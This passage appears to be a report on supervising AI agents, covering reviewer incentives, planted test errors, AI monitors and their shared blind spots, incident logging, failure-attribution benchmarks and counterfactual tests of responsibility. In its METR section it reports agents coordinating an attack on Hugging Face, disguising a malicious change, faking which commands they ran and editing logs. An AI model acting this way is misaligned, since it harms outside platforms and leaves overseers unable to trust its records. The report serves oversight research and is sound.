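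The theorem assumes the firm can't fine anyone. With fines, the firm could pay a wage of $1 per payment and fine the clerk $50 for each missed error at p = 2%, or $1,000 at p = 0.1%. In both cases, a careful clerk would lose an average of 10 cents per payment to fines, which the wage would cover. But many clerks couldn't pay a $1,000 fine.

### Paying by the batch or by the catch

Bundling tasks reduces the cost of getting people to check properly, without fines. *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2013) gives an example in which workers screen images for an auction website. Looking at an image costs $0.02 of a worker's time, and 5% of the images are obscene. The firm can test a report only by giving the same image to another worker, so the workers monitor each other. Someone who approves every image unseen will agree with an honest colleague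 95% of the time. The wage therefore has to be at least $0.40 per image to make looking worthwhile, and two workers cost $0.80. If workers must get every checked image in a batch of ten right to earn anything, guessing becomes much riskier, and the cost falls to just under $0.10 per image.

The same approach works for the payments clerk. Suppose the firm pays the clerk an $84 bonus for a batch of 50 payments only if none goes wrong. At a 2% error rate, a clerk who checks everything earns the bonus 90% of the time, compared with 36% for one who checks nothing. Checking therefore raises the clerk's expected bonus by just enough to cover the $45 of effort. On average the firm pays about $1.52 per payment instead of $50. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the firm can use batches of 1,000 payments and a bonus of $1,676, and the average cost per payment stays about the same.

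A second theorem in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* seems to contradict this, but its proof requires one payment rule to work at every error rate, so it doesn't apply to a firm that lengthens the batch as the AI improves. The theorem covers any payment rule based on accuracy, including batch bonuses. For reviewers who care only about average pay, it puts a lower limit on pay that grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. This limit rises by 77% as the error rate falls from 2% to 0.1%.

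Batches have other drawbacks. A careful clerk loses the whole bonus about one time in ten because a proper check missed an error. A clerk who hears about a mistake halfway through the batch also has no reason to check the rest.

The firm could instead pay for each genuine error the clerk catches. The bonus would still have to be $50 at p = 2% and $1,000 at p = 0.1%, but the firm would pay it only when there was an error to catch, so the average cost would be $0.90 per payment at any error rate. The theorems cover pay that depends only on whether the final output is correct, which is the same whether the clerk corrected a payment or the agent got it right, so they don't rule out this bonus.

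Paying per catch requires the firm to keep the agent's original version to compare with the clerk's. Somebody else must confirm that each reported error was real, or the clerk will report everything. The clerk must also have no way of causing errors, and even an honest clerk would lose income by telling the developer how to prevent them. At an error rate of 0.1%, a careful clerk would earn the bonus about once in 1,100 payments, and could easily get discouraged before the first one.

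### Planting errors on purpose

A firm can plant errors instead of waiting for real ones. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes sentinel tasks, test cases in which the firm knows the right answer and deliberately makes the AI's output wrong. These tasks serve the same purpose as Friday's secret instructions to shirk.

Suppose 5% of the payments the clerk sees are sentinels, and the clerk earns $20 for each one caught. Checking an item then earns the clerk an average of 5% × 90% × $20, or $0.90, which covers the effort. This amount doesn't depend on the agent's error rate, so the cost is $0.90 per item whether p is 2% or 0.1%. As long as the clerk can't tell sentinels from real payments, the clerk will give both the same attention.

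Sentinels also let the firm measure how much the clerk is checking. If 1,000 items include 50 sentinels, a careful clerk catches about 45 of them, and a clerk who checks half the items catches about 22. If the agent's real error rate is 0.1%, the same items contain about one real error, and the firm learns very little from whether the clerk catches it.

Firms and governments used planted tests long before AI agents existed. Rahman notes that the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at US airports, superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens and smuggles weapons past them. Police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see who would hand them in, and retailers hire mystery shoppers. These examples show that covert tests are practical, but they don't show how much the tests improve attention.

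Besides the bonuses, sentinels require someone to invent plausible wrong payments and make sure that none goes out if the clerk approves it. The clerk also spends time checking these fake payments, so the $900 in bonuses for 1,000 items pays for checks on only 950 real ones. The firm could cut the sentinels to 1% and raise the bonus to $100 for the same average pay, but it would then have only ten results to judge the clerk by.

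Sentinels may also help reviewers stay skilled, because reviewers need errors to learn from. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a reviewer whose skill grows when they deal with AI failures and fades when they leave the work to the AI. To avoid losing skill, the reviewer must engage properly with at least γ/(φπ + γ) of cases, where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the speed of learning and γ is the speed of forgetting. For example, if γ is 2% of φ, the minimum is 50% of cases at a 2% failure rate and 95% at 0.1%. Sentinels would give reviewers more failures to learn from, provided the firm tells them afterwards what they missed.

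The scheme depends on reviewers not recognising the sentinels. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* assumes that reviewers choose their effort before they know which items are planted. Suppose the clerk notices that every planted payment goes to a supplier with no earlier invoices. The clerk can then check only those 50 payments, collect the full $900 in bonuses for $45 of effort, and approve the other 950 unread. Reusing the agent's real past errors as sentinels would make them harder to spot. How quickly reviewers learn to recognise sentinels remains an open question. The paper reports that its method cut the budget needed for a given level of statistical precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data, but the human reviewers were simulated and behaved as the theory assumes.

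The firm can also cheat by planting fewer sentinels than it promised. If it promises 5% and plants 1%, its bonus bill for 1,000 items falls from $900 to $180, and the clerk may keep checking for some time before noticing. Bohren and Kravitz dismiss one of their own contracts as implausible for a similar reason. It pays workers only if the firm checks their work, so the firm saves money by not checking. To guard against cheating, the payments firm could give an outsider a sealed list of the sentinels before each batch, or divide a fixed pool of money among its clerks according to how many sentinels each one catches. Rahman has a version with two workers in which Robinson and the workers pay each other. The payments always add up to zero, so the owner spends nothing and has no reason to lie about the secret instructions.

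### How carefully people check

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how people's effort changes with the AI's confidence. In their experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true, after seeing the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned to each statement being true. Participants earned 35 cents per correct answer, and greater accuracy also improved their chance of winning $20. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certain to be true than when the AI put the probability at 50%.

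This isn't necessarily laziness, because the probabilities were well calibrated and there was little for a check to correct when the AI was certain. But when the AI was confident, participants were less accurate than they would have been by copying it, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Their overall accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 73.3% if they had copied the AI every time.

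Agarwal and colleagues predicted that accuracy would rise to 75.1% if the AI alone decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest with its help. A second experiment broadly confirmed their predictions. This also makes attribution easier, since it's clear which cases a person decided, but nobody would catch the AI's mistakes in the cases it decided alone.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to take an action. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do object when a decision seems worth their attention.

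Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one of the approval requests contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own automated check. Even so, one in seven is a very low refusal rate for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

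Research on other approval systems suggests reasons for this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched approval requests off, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. In 31, the request showed a command without its consequences, so even an attentive user couldn't have judged it, and a bonus for vigilance wouldn't have helped.

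*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several requests and then watched the agent try another way to reach the same goal. Fewer approval requests don't always mean less supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than other users, but also interrupt the agent more often.

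### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A checker with plenty of time and skill may still have a reason to report what the client wants to hear. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

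For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated a random selection of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, far fewer plants falsely passed, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the random assignment, the source of the money or the repeat measurements mattered most. But it does show that better incentives for checkers can change the conduct of the parties they check. It also gives reason for caution when an AI developer chooses and pays the people who evaluate its products. For example, Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to attack its coding agent, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with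 the automated check running. That result may be accurate, but the Gujarat auditors' reports also looked reassuring until someone repeated the measurements.

### AI systems as monitors

An AI monitor avoids the contracting paradox because no one has to pay it a bonus to keep it checking carefully. Anthropic ran its automated check on the same dangerous commands it had shown the testers. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%) and did equally well early and late in a session.

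| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands the automated check missed were also harder for people to recognise. A firm that multiplied the two miss rates, as if the mistakes were unrelated, would overestimate its protection.

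Results from real use also support this, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Shared blind spots could be worse when the agent and its monitor are both AI systems. Suppose the payments agent gets 2% of payments wrong, and an AI monitor catches 90% of ordinary errors. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, 0.2% of payments go out wrong. But suppose half of the agent's errors come from reading an account number from the wrong part of an invoice, and the monitor misses all of these because it is built on the same model and misreads the invoice in the same way. Then 1.1% of payments go out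 wrong. If the firm's sentinels contain only ordinary errors, the monitor will still score 90% on them.

Firms should therefore test an AI monitor with errors that its developer didn't choose. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this for Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve its automated check, and Apollo then retested it with others that Anthropic hadn't seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks matter for the same reason that a clerk mustn't recognise sentinels. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

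Rahman showed how a firm can avoid needing an endless chain of monitors, each checking the one before. Suppose a clerk finds a shortcut for checking. If the shortcut would ever give different results from a proper check, the firm can sometimes create a situation that reveals the difference and make the clerk's pay depend on the result. If the shortcut always gives the same results, it detects errors just as well, so the firm has no reason to forbid it. The clerk might then find a shortcut for the shortcut, but Rahman proved that this search ends if, for example, everyone has a finite number of choices.

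The proof allows rewards to be as large as necessary and rules out collusion. The firm must also know which situations would expose a shortcut, which may be hard if the monitor is an AI that fails in ways nobody has thought to test.

Somebody still has to choose which errors to plant. A manager whose bonus depends on a high catch rate will choose easy ones, and a manager on a flat salary has no particular reason to invent difficult ones. Alchian and Demsetz's owner is better suited to this job than to watching the workers, because the owner loses $100,000 when the planted errors are too easy and a real one gets through. The clerks' bonuses should come from a fixed pool, though, so that the owner can't save money by planting fewer errors or denying that a clerk caught one.

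## Keeping records that show who did what

When the firm's $100,000 goes to the wrong account, the bank statement shows the amount, the account and the date, but not whether the agent misread the invoice, whether a fraudster had altered it, or whether the clerk looked at it before approving the payment. Investigators can establish these facts only if the firm's systems recorded them at the time, so the firm has to choose what to log before it knows what will go wrong.

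### A record for the payments team

The table shows a useful record of one wrong payment. The agent had taken an old account number from the bottom of an invoice.

| What to record | Entry for the wrong payment | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Pay this week's invoices, using the bank details on each invoice | Did the agent ignore its instructions or follow bad ones? |
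| Model and version | Version 3.2, which the developer released two days earlier | Did an update cause the error, and can anyone rerun the same agent? |
| Data the agent saw | An invoice with the current account at the top and an old one at the bottom | Did the agent misread a good invoice or correctly copy a false one? |
| Each action | Copied the old account into the payment form, without looking up past payments | At which step did the error enter? |
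| What the clerk's screen showed | The supplier's name and the amount, but no account number | Could the clerk have noticed the error? |
| How long the clerk looked | Three seconds | Did the clerk check at all? |
| What the clerk changed | Nothing | Did the wrong account come from the agent or the clerk? |
| What the clerk approved | This exact version of the payment, at 14:02, under the clerk's own login | Who authorised it, and did anything change afterwards? |

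One row missing from the record can reverse the conclusion. The clerk approved the payment in three seconds, but the screen left out the account number, so a clerk who studied it for an hour would have approved the same payment. An investigator who didn't know what the screen showed would call the clerk negligent, when the fault was in the form's design.

An approval alone doesn't show whether anyone read the payment, so the system also has to log when each payment appears on the clerk's screen and when it disappears.

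Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much missing log entries affect the tracing of failures. They collected 220 failed runs of three AI agent systems and had a language model investigate each one, giving it the correct result of the task. With complete logs, the model identified the responsible component 66% of the time and the decisive step 30% of the time. When the logs left out the inputs each component had received, and so didn't show what information it had acted on, these figures fell to 56% and 19%.

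### Actions and explanations

Every row in the table describes something the agent or the clerk did, saw or received. The firm could also ask the agent why it chose the old account, but the firm should store the answer separately, as a claim to check against the log. A language model answers by generating new text from whatever information it still has about the job. It may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the original choice, and the copy of the model that answers may never have processed the invoice.

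METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains examples of how agents' accounts can mislead. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent lost part of its memory when its computing environment reset, and later found messages it had written but didn't remember sending. Another submitted a malicious change to a code repository with a description that made it sound harmless.

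The reasoning an agent writes while it works is better evidence, because it at least dates from before the action. METR relied on it to work out why agents had joined the attack. Many seemed to assume that their task's automated scorer wouldn't look at their reasoning, which may be why it was so candid. An agent that expects an investigator to read its reasoning might write something different.

### The Who&When benchmark

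Somebody still has to read the logs, which takes a long time. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could read them instead. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have up to 130 steps.

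For each log, a method has to identify the responsible agent and the step containing the "decisive error". An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the rest of the run adjust, would have turned failure into success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o examine the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading one step at a time worked best for finding the decisive step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%. On the short logs, reading the whole log was less accurate for finding that step than random guessing, which was right 19% of the time.

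The results were more useful in aggregate. On the Magentic-One logs, all three methods correctly identified which agent had made the most decisive errors. A firm with dozens of failures could therefore learn which agent to fix first, even though it couldn't trust the methods' answer for any single failure.

### What raised the scores in 2026

By late 2026, the best methods identified the right agent in roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the logs, and the right step in a third to a half. The table compares results, in percentages, from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026; first two rows) and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

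| Model and method | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o, with error tracing | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompt | 67.9 | 35.7 | 65.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt | 78.6 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, plain prompt | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |

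Liao and colleagues improved the results without a newer model. Their method works backwards from the wrong final answer to find the earlier steps that supplied its information. It then follows those steps forward, noting where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and the model predicts which correction would have made the run succeed. When the model picked the candidates without this tracing, it found the right step in only 19% of the long logs.

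Zheng and colleagues found that newer models can reach similar accuracy with a plain prompt. Their percentages imply a test set of only 28 long logs, so each log is worth 3.6 points and small differences mean little. A newer model also does not always improve the tracing method, since Liao and colleagues got lower scores with three more recent open-weight models than with GPT-4o.

A model's internal activity may also contain more information about a failure than its answer does. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small models as they read the logs. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. But the classifier learned from labelled logs, so its accuracy may partly reflect where annotators tend to place the error.

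Most of the remaining difficulty in attribution seems to come from agents working together. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its tests on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, because attribution accuracy on them was already close to its maximum.

### Who decides which answer is right

These scores measure agreement with labels that human experts had trouble agreeing on. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling Who&When, about 27 minutes per log. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they discussed those cases until they all agreed.

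Before any discussion, Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 0.91 for the critical step in one set of runs and 0.67 in another, with longer runs and more code. But the 0.67 covers only runs on which at least two of the three annotators had agreed, so it probably understates how hard the task was.

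Some researchers use AI models as annotators. For *ReCast* (2026), three models each chose the root cause of 1,496 failures. All three agreed on 766, and 384 needed manual review. A method may do well against such labels partly because its output resembles that of other AI models.

Even perfect agreement among annotators wouldn't settle who the culprit was, because the benchmarks use different rules. Suppose the clerk's screen had shown the account number, and the clerk approved the payment anyway. Correcting either the agent's entry or the clerk's approval would have prevented the loss. The agent is the culprit under Zhang and colleagues' rule, because its error came first. Chen and colleagues treat a mistake as recoverable until a checker who is supposed to catch it fails to, so under their rule the culprit is the clerk. Both papers apply their rules only to AI systems, but two investigators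 of the payments case could disagree about the culprit in the same way, even if they agreed on everything in the log.

Looking for a single culprit is questionable when work is done jointly. *SIRCA* (2026) tested its method partly on 50 telecommunications runs whose labels allow several root causes per failure, but had to reduce its answer to one step for the Who&When benchmark.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found that only 66 contained a step that made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early, and by convention the failure was labeled at the step where it stopped. Always choosing the last step, without reading the log, was therefore correct 67% to 96% of the time in their tests, but it did little better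 than chance on failures with a verified decisive step. A method's high score means little until it has been compared with such simple rules, though they found that several published methods still clearly outperform them on other data.

### Reconstructing the roles of 1,200 agents

METR's investigation shows what tracing responsibility involves on a much larger scale. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked with more than 70,000 messages and files, and eventually with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

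They reconstructed the agents' roles by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. One agent had set up the main message board. Another became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. It also appointed recruiters, which persuaded other agents to risk failing their own tasks by running experiments. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Someone who read only those agents' transcripts could easily have missed the coordinator's influence.

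OpenAI selected the first transcripts, about 285 of them, by searching for signs of the intrusion, but its later check suggested that they covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. After OpenAI supplied a broader set, METR took 100 random messages and looked for the exact action that produced each one. It found the action for 93 and could link nearly all the rest to a likely author.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When METR tested this method on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The estimates were good enough to put the stages of a five-day incident in order, but not to show whether a clerk looked at a payment for three seconds or two minutes.

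Some records were also false. In at least 96 transcripts, agents made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Agents also edited log files they could reach. This didn't affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI recorded those through a separate mechanism. A payments firm should likewise keep its log where neither the agent nor the clerk can change it.

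METR had too much material to read by hand, so it delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made errors that METR took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so METR couldn't question it. Recording a model's version is much less useful if nobody can run that version again.

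### Record-keeping duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act will require logging only for systems it classifies as high-risk. As *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026) explains, Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. For most of these systems, Article 12 describes what the logs should make possible but doesn't list the required entries, so a log could comply without showing how long a review took. For remote biometric identification, however, the log must identify the people who verified the results.

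None of these duties applies yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The new compliance dates, according to the National Law Review, are 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

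Paying invoices isn't among these examples, so the payments firm may not have to keep such a log under the Act. Keeping the log for only the six-month minimum would still be unwise, because a dispute over a lost payment can easily last longer and a court may ask for the evidence.

### Privacy, surveillance and control of the log

A complete record of what the agent saw contains every supplier's bank details, and anyone who stole the record could use them for fraud. The firm can reduce this risk by leaving the invoices in its existing archive and logging only which version of each invoice the agent read. It then has to keep those versions in the archive for as long as it keeps the log.

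Timing the clerk is harder to defend, because the firm would be recording someone's whole working day to explain a handful of errors. A clerk who knows about the timer can also leave a payment on the screen without reading it. Planted errors are a better test of whether the clerk generally pays attention, but they can't show whether the clerk looked at the payment that went wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to store the times, look at them only after a loss, and keep them out of routine performance reviews. If the firm used an AI system to rate clerks from their logs, that system could count as high-risk under the AI Act's employment rules, even if the payments agent didn't.

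The party that holds the log may also be the one under investigation. OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation could cover and could redact non-public information from the report, although the two organisations agreed on the list of questions. METR said that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those noted in the report, but acknowledged that some of its own drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called for investigators to have the kind of access given to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers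 investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

The payments firm has the same conflict of interest if its log shows that a manager designed the clerk's screen badly. It could send an outsider a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the log. The outsider could later confirm that nobody had edited the log, without seeing its contents. A fingerprint can't expose entries that were false or missing from the start. To find gaps, an investigator could repeat METR's sampling test by picking random payments from the bank's records and trying to trace each one through the firm's log to an action by the agent and an approval by the clerk.

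## Testing what would have happened otherwise

Suppose the firm's log records that the agent copied an old account number into the payment form, and that the clerk approved the payment without checking it. The log doesn't show whether either of them made a difference to the loss. To determine that, an investigator has to work out what would have happened if the agent or the clerk had acted differently. A statement about what would have happened in such a case is called a counterfactual.

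### The but-for test

The investigator names the outcome and lists the decisions that may have contributed to it. For each decision, the investigator then chooses a baseline, which is the conduct to substitute for what the person or agent did, and asks whether the outcome would still have occurred. If not, the decision is a "but-for" cause. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, which deal with civil wrongs such as negligence.

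In the payments example, the outcome is the loss of $100,000. The agent's baseline is to enter the right account number, and the clerk's is to check carefully. If the agent had entered the right number, the loss would certainly not have happened. If the clerk had checked carefully, the probability of avoiding the loss would have been 0.9. So the agent's error is definitely a but-for cause, and the clerk's skipped check very probably is.

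The answer can change with how the investigator describes the outcome. In a story that Halpern adapts, a patient called Billy needs one dose of a medicine. Monday's doctor treats him, so Tuesday's doctor doesn't. If Monday's doctor had forgotten, Tuesday's would have treated him. Monday's treatment is therefore a cause of Billy's quick recovery, but not of his being alive on Wednesday. Similarly, if the clerk had caught the wrong account number and sent the payment back for correction, the supplier would still have been paid late, by one day. The skipped check therefore didn't cause the delay, though it probably caused the loss.

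The result also depends on which decisions the investigator lists, because the test can't identify someone as a cause if their decision isn't on the list. For example, an investigator who lists only the agent's and the clerk's decisions would overlook a manager who had left the account number off the clerk's screen.

### When either of two approvals is enough

Now suppose the firm asks two AI agents to confirm any change to a supplier's bank details, and one confirmation is enough to release the money. A fraudster sends a forged letter with a new account number, and both agents confirm it. If either agent had refused, the other's confirmation would still have released the money, so by the but-for test, neither confirmation caused the loss.

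One repair is the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a condition is a cause if it is a "necessary element of a sufficient set" of conditions. The forged letter, the firm's one-confirmation rule and the first agent's confirmation were together sufficient for the loss, but the letter and the rule would not have been sufficient on their own. The first agent's confirmation is therefore a cause, and the same argument applies to the second's.

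*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* adapts this test to groups of agents. An agent is responsible if it belongs to a group whose conduct guarantees the outcome, and the conduct of the other members alone would not guarantee it. This condition is hard to meet when chance affects the outcome. Suppose the clerk carefully checks a wrong payment but misses the error, which happens one time in ten. The agent's error and the clerk's check didn't guarantee a loss, so neither party is responsible under this version of the test. To avoid this, an investigator can treat the clerk's bad luck as one of the conditions in the set or, as the paper also does, measure how much each party's conduct changed the probability of a loss.

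The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl instead define conduct as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had the other facts been different in some way. If the second agent hadn't confirmed the forged account, the loss would have depended on the first agent's confirmation, which is therefore a cause.

This test would count too many things as causes without a limit on the imagined changes. Suppose the second confirmation arrived a minute after the first had released the money. It had no effect, but the loss would have depended on it if the first agent had refused. Halpern and Pearl exclude such cases by also holding fixed what really happened on the way to the outcome. If we hold fixed that the second confirmation didn't release the money, removing the first confirmation prevents the loss even though the second agent confirmed, so the second confirmation isn't a cause.

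An investigator needs evidence of which confirmation released the money to apply this limit. Halpern compares this to evidence in a murder trial about which side of the body a bullet entered. For the payments firm, the evidence would be two reliable timestamps in the log.

### How close a party came to deciding the outcome

The definitions so far sort conduct into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* instead gives each cause a degree of responsibility, 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. Anything that isn't a cause gets zero.

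Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before any one vote decides the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so each of those six voters has a degree of 1. The table applies the same rule to the payments firm.

| Case | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility |
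|---|---|---|
| The agent enters a wrong account and nobody checks | 0 | 1 |
| Two agents confirm a forged account, and one confirmation is enough | 1 | 1/2 each |
| Ten agents confirm it, and one confirmation is enough | 9 | 1/10 each |
| Two agents confirm it, and the firm requires both | 0 | 1 each |
| An agent confirms it after the money has gone | Not a cause | 0 |

The eleven voters' degrees add up to 1.83, and those of the six winning voters in the close election add up to 6, rather than 1, so these degrees are not shares of the outcome.

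Under this rule, a firm with two careless agents could also reduce each one's degree of responsibility from 1/2 to 1/10 by adding eight more agents that approve everything, even though nobody would be more careful and the firm would be no safer. Requiring both confirmations is better for both safety and attribution, because a fraudster then has to fool two agents, and each agent that confirms a forged account is a but-for cause of the loss.

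### Inferring the luck in a particular case

When chance affects the result, an investigator needs a way to change one decision while keeping the luck of the actual case. A structural causal model does this with equations that each describe how one event follows from earlier events and a chance term, which covers everything the model leaves out. The investigator infers the chance terms from what happened, then changes one decision and runs the equations forward with the same chance terms.

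Suppose the clerk glanced at the incorrect payment and missed the error. A glance catches 50% of errors, and a careful check catches 90%. Assume that a careful check catches every error a glance would catch. Out of 100 errors, a glance misses 50, and a careful check would catch 40 of those. The probability that a careful check would have prevented the loss is therefore 40/50, or 0.8. This is lower than 0.9 because the failed glance is evidence that this error was hard to spot.

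That answer depends on the assumption that a careful check catches everything a glance would. If careful clerks sometimes overlook errors that a glance would catch, a careful check could catch more than 40 of the other 50, possibly all of them. The probability could then be anywhere from 0.8 to 1. Recording more glances and careful checks won't narrow this range, because every value in it fits success rates of 50% and 90%.

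Researchers usually get a single answer by adding an assumption about how luck works. The assumption in this example is a simple case of what *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2023) calls noise monotonicity. The paper accepts that such assumptions often fail in practice. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) suggests that investigators could use upper and lower limits instead. A range such as "80% to 100%" is less tidy than a single figure, but the evidence supports it.

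### When one decision depends on another

A change to an early decision can also change the decisions that follow. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) uses two stories about an assassin to show how this causes problems for the usual tests.

In the first, the assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and will use the second only if the water is still clean. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. Without the first poisoning, the victim would still die, because the assassin would use the second chance. The victim survives only if both decisions change, so the but-for cause is poisoning the water the first time together with *not* poisoning it the second time. Including the second decision is odd, since leaving the water alone harmed nobody.

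In the other story, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Under the version of Halpern and Pearl's definition used in the paper, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death because, with the poison still in the wine, an antidote there would have saved the victim. But the assassin would have seen that antidote too and poisoned the water instead, so nothing the bodyguard could have done with the antidote would have helped.

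Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that takes into account what each party knew. They begin with a smallest set of decisions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. A decision in that set is part of the cause if the party would still have had the same information when making it, and part of the background otherwise. In the first story, the assassin would have found clean water at the second chance, so that decision is background and the first poisoning is the whole cause. In the second story, changing the assassin's choice is enough to prevent the outcome, so the bodyguard's decision is not part of the cause.

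This matters for AI agents that retry failed tasks. Suppose an agent pays a forged invoice in the morning, and would have paid it in the afternoon if the morning payment hadn't gone through. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the agent a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because two decisions would have to change to prevent the payment. An agent that would have given up after one attempt gets 1. The persistent agent is more dangerous but gets the lower score. Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by not counting an agent's own background decisions, so both agents get 1.

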